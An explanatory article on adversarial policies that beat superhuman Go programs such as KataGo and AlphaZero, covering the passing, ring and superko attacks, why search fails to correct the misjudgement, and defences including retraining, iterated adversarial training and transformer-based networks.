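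Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, since it works only under computer scoring. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) replies that KataGo trained under these rules more often than under any others, and that its safety under human rules is largely luck because it has no information about how people score a game. The researchers had also turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass as a human would.

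The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that forbids passing when a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, and they started training a new adversary.

### Capture and the ring

The second attack depends on how capture works in Go. A stone's *liberties* are the empty points next to it along the lines of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A surrounded group can survive if it encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

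The new adversary, called the cyclic adversary, starts by placing a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group, connecting its own stones into a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. Without two eyes, the ring can survive only by breaking out or capturing some of the enemy stones inside or around it. KataGo plays elsewhere, and eventually the adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures all of it.

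In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began building its small inner group on move 20 and started to surround the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The researchers think someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move.

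David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network miscounts the liberties of a group that forms a ring. Most of its layers pass information only between nearby points, so the network has to add up a long group's liberties by passing a running count from stone to stone. In a chain with two ends, the count stops at an end, but in a ring it can return to where it started and add the same liberties again. After a second trip round, a ring with six liberties would seem to have twelve and look very safe. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so self-play would do little to correct such an error.

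### Win rates against more search

The table shows how the cyclic adversary did against KataGo with different amounts of search. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
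| 10,000,000 | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The drop from 82% may therefore be chance, though the drop from 97.3% is too large for that. The ten-million-visit search also ran on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken a search of a given size. But a search that large is already impractical for most purposes, since each move would take more than an hour on a good home computer.

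Search helps KataGo much less against the adversary than against ordinary opponents. In normal play, one KataGo network gains an estimated 834 Elo points when its search grows 50-fold, from 1,600 to 80,000 visits. Against the adversary, an increase of about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million visits, improves KataGo's results by the equivalent of only about 460 Elo points.

Training the cyclic adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Most of that computation went to KataGo's own large searches late in the adversary's training. A version from about halfway through, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

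### A weak player with one strong plan

The cyclic adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points playing Black and by 65.5 playing White. When the team put it on a public Go server for a month, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about novice level. The project's page *Human games* acknowledges a flaw in the test, which is that the adversary predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. It might have done somewhat better with a good model of them.

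The adversary also does much worse against other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. In both cases it was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best human players would struggle to win 1% of such games.

The low figures reflect the adversary's limits more than its opponents' ability to resist the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the plan without a computer's help. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move. On the public server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage,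 a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art.

So several programs share the misjudgement, but the adversary's method of inducing it works best against the program it trained against. Scientific American quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Why search doesn't save the ring

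In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture, though in some games it fluctuates wildly first.

The ring of stones stays on the board in nearly every continuation, so the network makes the same mistake at nearly every leaf, and averaging thousands of those evaluations doesn't correct it. The network's evaluation becomes accurate once the adversary has captured the ring, so the search has to reach the capture to get an accurate value.

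The networks also make that line hard for the search to find. If the ring were safe, filling its liberties would be pointless for the attacker, and defending it would waste a turn for KataGo. Networks that wrongly rate the ring as safe are therefore likely to give both kinds of moves low priors and mediocre values, which leads to few visits.

To see how much search KataGo needs to find the correct move, the researchers took ten games that an earlier version of the adversary had won when KataGo used 1,600 visits. In each game, Pelrine found the last position where KataGo could still have won. They then gave KataGo more visits from that position.

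| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranks a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

This is a better test of KataGo's judgement than win rates are, because the ring is already on the board. With more search, a program might lose fewer games just because it happens to build fewer rings.

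KataGo does much worse against the adversary's final version, which had trained against larger searches. The researchers took five positions from games this version had won against KataGo with a million visits, and let KataGo search each position for a billion visits. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

The final adversary seems to have learned to set longer traps. The researchers compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 of the earlier version's wins. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture was 8.4 for the final version and 6.4 for the earlier one.

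The adversary's training history fits this explanation. After 220 million training steps, it was winning with a different plan, which led KataGo to build a large group that was short of liberties and usually needed rescuing at once. This plan consistently beat the raw network but won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary switched to rings at around 270 million steps, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million, when its traps became longer. Search had removed the mistakes that a few moves could expose, and training against search then selected for mistakes that took more moves to expose.

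### What changes inside the network

The researchers also looked for signs of the misjudgement in KataGo's networks. They made pairs of nearly identical positions, where one version had a stone or two changed or moved to break the ring. The change did not affect the best move, the safety of any group or which player was ahead. An accurate evaluator would give both versions nearly the same value, but many of the networks gave them very different ones.

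They then compared the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers its layers calculate. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. As a check, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and those channels no longer stood out.

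The same channels also differed between the network under attack and a later one that had trained on some ring positions, which makes it more likely that they are involved in the error. But the researchers didn't change the channels to see whether the evaluation improved, and they caution that the cause may be in an earlier layer. Differences between the two networks were already pronounced by about layer 21.

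The experiment shows that the misjudgement depends on the ring's shape and not on one exact arrangement of stones. That explains why the misjudgement persists as the search plays moves elsewhere on the board.

### An attack on AlphaZero

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) attacked a version of AlphaZero they had trained themselves. Their method is close to the one used against KataGo. The attacker learns by playing a fixed opponent, and its search draws the opponent's moves from the opponent's policy network.

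In Go, the attacker trained by Timbers and colleagues found a winning plan at every amount of search they tried, though it took longer when AlphaZero searched more. The plan resembles the passing attack. AlphaZero passes when the board is nearly full, and the computer's scoring counts dead stones that a human would have removed. In chess, the attacker beat a version of AlphaZero from early in training but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker may never have won a game against the later versions, and so had nothing to learn from.

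*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that, in a later version of the study, the attacker won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Estimates of that AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits range from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly better than the best, depending on the comparison.

In KataGo, 32 visits were enough to defeat the passing attack, but that version of the attack had trained only against the raw network. An attacker that trains against a searching opponent can also look for positions where the search fails, which may explain the 65% at 800 visits.

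Timbers and colleagues describe a failure in which the policy network gives passing such a low prior that the search doesn't consider it until very late in the game. When it does, the value network rates the pass at 1.0, a certain win on their scale from 0 to 1, so the search visits it many times. In one case, further search lowered the pass's value to 0.23, which is much closer to the truth. By then the pass had more visits than any other move, so AlphaZero still played it.

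Here the search corrected its estimate, but the program still chose the bad move because that move had the most visits. Choosing by visits guards against moves that have only just begun to look good, but a move that starts to look bad late in the search may already have the most visits.

### Adding meaningless stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used positions from recorded games rather than training an opponent. They added one or two stones that make no real difference, such as a stone deep inside territory that already belongs to one side, and checked whether the program still played sensibly.

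To judge the positions automatically, they used KataGo's strongest available network with 800 passes of search and gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. An attack succeeded if the program played well in the original position but, after the change, chose a move that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. The table shows how many of 19 AlphaGo Zero games contained at least one position where an attack on KataGo succeeded.

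| KataGo's passes per move | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw network) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

With one added stone, the attack succeeds more often at 5 and 10 passes than against the raw network. This is only weak evidence that a tiny search makes KataGo more vulnerable, because the difference between 84% and 100% is three games. The attack also looks for new positions at each amount of search and counts only those that KataGo originally played well. If a small search helps KataGo play more of the original positions correctly, the attack has more positions to work with.

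By 50 passes, the attack is clearly less effective. The remaining failures seem to come mostly from the policy network. In one position, Black can kill a large group of white stones, but the added stones lower the prior of the killing move so much that the search can't discover how good it is in 50 passes. Lan and colleagues noticed that the policy network relies heavily on where the last stone was played. When they averaged its output over two orderings of the recent moves, the one-stone attack's success rate against the raw network fell from 84% to 58%.

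Amateur players checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could confirm that the chosen move was bad in every example from the raw network, but in only 70% of those where the program had searched, because search had removed the most obvious mistakes.

The main objection to this design is that the positions could hardly arise in a game. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, so adding the stones puts a poor move by KataGo itself into that input. An opponent who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have much easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues accept that they have no way to steer a program into these positions, but they object that the passing attack would lose under realistic scoring. The ring attack avoids both problems because it uses only legal moves from the start of a game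 and wins by capturing stones.

### Correction or exploitation?

Search corrects the network's error about rings, but slowly and incompletely. As KataGo searches more, the adversary wins less often, and KataGo finds more of the winning moves in the ten test positions. If search were exploiting the error, these results would get worse. In some positions, however, KataGo doesn't find the right move even with a billion visits.

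The adversary's falling win rates probably overstate how much search corrects KataGo's errors, because the more KataGo searches, the more the adversary underestimates its replies. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, five of them by blundering from a winning position. It found the right move in all five positions when the researchers had it predict KataGo's replies by running a search for KataGo, though one position required 100,000 simulated visits per reply.

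The adversary is the optimizer that exploits the error. In the argument about actors and graders, a capable actor finds whatever the grader overrates. The adversary fits that description better than KataGo's search does, because about a million training games rewarded it for reaching positions that KataGo misjudges. Its reward was the actual result of each game, so its high scores were real wins. KataGo's self-play had used more than 50 times as many games without fixing the problem, because it gave neither side an incentive to form rings.

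KataGo's search may also be partly to blame. It sends more visits to moves with high values, and the network overrates positions with a ring. Over a whole game, the search may therefore lead KataGo to help build the ring and then leave it undefended.

One finding gives this some support. As the adversary improved against strong KataGo networks, it won less often against a very early one. The researchers found no sign that the early network judged the danger better. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The stronger networks didn't make those extra moves, so they lost the game when they misjudged the group. But this compares networks playing without search, so it doesn't show that more search has the same effect.

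Building the ring is not always a mistake. In one of Pelrine's games, completing it was KataGo's best move at the time, and the losing error came later. By then, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is close to 100% after almost any move. Because these values differ so little, they neither strongly favor the losing moves nor favor defending, and the search's visits mostly follow the priors.

Exploitation in the strict sense would require positions where the raw network defends the ring but the search chooses a move that doesn't. Leela's endgames contained a few mistakes of this kind, so KataGo's games against the adversary may contain some too. The ten test positions can't show whether they do, because the smallest search in that experiment had 1,600 visits and the researchers didn't report the raw network's choices. Later defences have changed how often the attack works, but *Adversarial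 policies in Go* reports that new adversaries still beat them.

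## Attempts to remove the weakness in Go programs

Neither search nor ordinary self-play reliably corrects KataGo's misjudgement of rings. An obvious remedy is to put rings into the training games.

KataGo has been trained to correct this weakness since December 2022. At first, about 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-written positions that imitated the cyclic adversary's plan, so that its value network could learn what happens to a surrounded ring. Go players online then found other kinds of ring, and adding positions with these raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

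KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary after enough training on ring positions. But when the researchers retrained the adversary against an updated network from May 2023, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

### Retraining against KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks, along with two of their own: alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of network. The adversaries worked under the same conditions as before.

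The table shows the results of adversaries retrained against three KataGo networks. The second column gives each adversary's total training, including that of the earlier adversaries it started from.

| KataGo network | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate, 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 13% | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
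| May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training. This worked against those attacks. The adversary that had won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network won only 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits.

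The adversaries differed as well as the networks, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo was getting worse at handling rings. At 65,536 visits, the adversary with the oblong ring won 35% of its games against the December network, more than the adversary trained specifically to beat that network did.

Once one attack existed, developing a new one from it took relatively little computation. Between the introduction of ring positions and May 2024, KataGo received about 18,400 GPU-days of further training, most of it ordinary self-play. (A GPU-day is one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100, running for one day.) Retraining the older adversary to beat the resulting version of KataGo took 293 GPU-days, and the adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped.

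People can use these attacks too. Pelrine, who had learned the original attack, needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the first retrained adversary's plan. With the oblong ring, Pelrine beat the network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December network that doesn't use rings. They started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had learned to use rings, in the hope that it would learn a different attack. Training the new adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits. They estimate that this KataGo network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

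The attack relies on *superko*, a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo adds a stone to one of its own, and the adversary captures both by placing a single stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but superko forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position. The adversary has arranged the board so that capturing the two stones also rescues a group of its own that had looked dead.

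KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Giving away the two stones wouldn't have helped KataGo under other rules either.

Search corrects this mistake much more easily than it corrects the ring, because the consequences always appear within a few moves. The adversary's win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits, and Pelrine, who could carry out the attack against the raw network, failed at 256 and 512 visits. For the attack to work, KataGo has to search the gift enough to rate it highly, but not enough to reach the adversary's next moves. More visits make that balance harder to achieve.

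The gift attack is therefore closer to an isolated error, while the ring is closer to a shared one because the attacker can make the trap longer.

Training also made this particular attack fail. After Wu added positions from it to the training data, the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had only a small number of ring positions in the training mix, and they added new ones only after somebody had found them. The second defence was more systematic. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps:

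1. They trained the victim on a mixture of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. They stopped the victim from learning and trained the adversary to beat it again.

They did this nine times. In every round, the victim, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries. It lost little general strength, though the original KataGo network won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

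Even so, the adversary from the ninth round won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its total training used 26% as much computation as the victim's. It also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against.

All nine adversaries used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position, and especially the group of stones inside it. The last adversary built a small diamond, which the victim surrounded with a square. These differences hardly matter to a human player, because the defence is always to capture the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties. But the victim had to learn many of the variations separately.

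The rounds also showed that a vulnerable victim can easily look safe. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims, but the final adversary later beat all of those victims. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck while training.

### How training and search work together

The researchers then tested the final victim as an outside attacker might, by training new adversaries that had never played the victims from the earlier rounds. The table compares the new adversaries with the one from the ninth round.

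| Adversary | Training compute, as a share of the victim's | Win rate, 512 visits | Win rate, 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, started from a version without rings | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| New, started from the original cyclic adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% |
| Ninth round | 26% | – | 59% |

The first new adversary began without rings but ended up using them. It gets the victim to build its ring partly from *bamboo joints*, pairs of stones with a gap between them that are normally hard to separate. In a game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the first joint appears on move 24 and a large ring has formed by move 102. At the end, the adversary threatens to cut a joint. The victim connects it, which fills the ring's last liberty, and loses the whole ring on the next move. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of several exposed enemy stones.

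This mistake has an immediate consequence, which may be why a longer search avoids it. The original KataGo network also had 4,096 visits when it lost 97% of its games to the original adversary. The final victim has much the same search but a better-trained network, and it loses only 4% or 5% of its games to the new adversaries. The mistakes that these adversaries can still exploit after that training seem to be ones that search can expose.

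With 4 visits per move, the victims often lost even to adversaries they had trained against, but they usually won with 16 or more. Training improved the network enough for a short search to find the defence, but the network's first choice was still unreliable.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits may also reflect weak attackers. The original adversary also took a long time to find a plan that worked against large searches, so the new ones might have improved with more training or a different starting point. The ninth-round adversary shows that better attacks existed, because its plan worked against 65,536 visits even though it never trained against more than 512.

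The new adversaries used 600 visits against the victim's 512, but the extra search doesn't fully explain their wins. With only 64 visits, they and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games against victims using 512.

Tseng and colleagues propose a useful way to judge how well search corrects a weakness. They fix one copy of a program at a set number of visits and measure how much search another copy needs to beat it. They then replace the fixed copy with an adversary and measure again. Every defended program needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself. Search still corrected mistakes, but less efficiently than in ordinary play.

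### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo's networks in these tests are *convolutional*, which means their layers mostly combine information from nearby points. A *vision transformer* divides the board into small patches, and each layer can exchange information between any two of them. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the project, says in *Beyond the Board* that this made transformers a promising defence against an attack that spans much of the board.

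No strong Go program used a vision transformer, so Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play. Training took 563 GPU-days, far less than KataGo's, and the program was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. They estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and slightly above it with 65,536. A version with 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals.

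Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits, though it plays so badly that it should win almost none. After 409 GPU-days of retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at 65,536 visits and found this the easiest of the new ring attacks to carry out.

Including the original adversary's training, this attack used more than four times as much computation as the transformer's training, but the retraining alone used less. The result shows that changing the architecture didn't remove the weakness.

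The researchers also built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning and the stones form a ring. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, so the error depends on the ring. A modest search of 2,048 visits was enough to correct the error in the original position, lowering White's estimated chance to 6.5%.

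As a check, the researchers trained a small convolutional network by the same method. It was vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploited wasn't peculiar to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which suggests the transformer may have been slightly more resistant.

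### ResTNet

Mixing convolutional and transformer blocks gave better results in a different test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built ResTNet, a network that alternates the two. They trained a ten-block version and a purely convolutional ten-block network on a million games by strong human players, then compared them.

The test used 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had beaten KataGo. Each test game began from a position where the ring was already on the board, and the network had to save the ring against the same adversary. Over 720 games, the adversary won 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet.

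Ju and colleagues also had the networks predict who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Predicting 0 for every stone would give an error of 1, so the convolutional network was often confidently wrong, and ResTNet still misjudged some of the rings badly.

The hybrid was better at other tasks that involve the whole board. It predicted the outcome of ladders correctly 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional network, and it did better in ordinary games against KataGo.

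These results are limited evidence that ResTNet is a defence, because the adversary had trained against KataGo, not ResTNet. After its ring training, KataGo also defeated old adversaries, but the researchers then trained new ones that beat it. Tests on a fixed set of openings can't show how ResTNet would do against an opponent that had learned to exploit it.

### What causes the weakness

The 11-by-11 position fits Wu's explanation that the network evaluates groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. The explanation doesn't require convolutional layers, because a transformer can also learn a shortcut that works in almost all of its training games, even if its design would allow a better rule. None of these experiments identifies the calculation that goes wrong.

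The transformer result shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution, but a much deeper transformer or some other architecture might still solve the problem. Sixteen layers might be too few to analyse a full-size board, but that wouldn't easily explain why the program also lost on 13-by-13 boards and misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 one. ResTNet suggests that architecture affects how often a network misjudges rings, even if it isn't the whole cause.

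Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only a copy of itself has little reason to explore unfamiliar plans. They acknowledge that deep learning more generally could also be at fault, since their transformer learned by self-play too.

The convolutional network in the ResTNet study learned from human games and still lost 70% of the games it played from ring positions, which is evidence that self-play is not the only cause of the weakness. Large rings are rare in human games too, so both kinds of training provide too few examples of them.

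Training on more examples helps, but only up to a point. The professional who beat the transformer program used the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed it, until Wu added positions from the opening to its training. That problem was fairly narrow, whereas rings can differ in size, in the stones inside them and in how many liberties each group has. What the networks learn from one kind of ring doesn't reliably apply to another.

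### Where the contest stands

Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114. Defense is still difficult because a defender has to deal with every attack that works, since an attacker needs only one.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them, and developing training methods that generalize better from each attack. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of the program. A program could also keep learning while an adversary is trying to beat it, so the adversary would have no fixed target. They didn't test any of these ideas.

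In 2026, after those experiments, the KataGo project released networks with a transformer design. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that they give significantly stronger analysis for the same amount of search and misread complicated fights less often. This doesn't show whether they handle rings better, because earlier networks became stronger in ordinary play without losing the weakness. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for the 2026 networks. A fair test would require training a new adversary against the 2026 networks.
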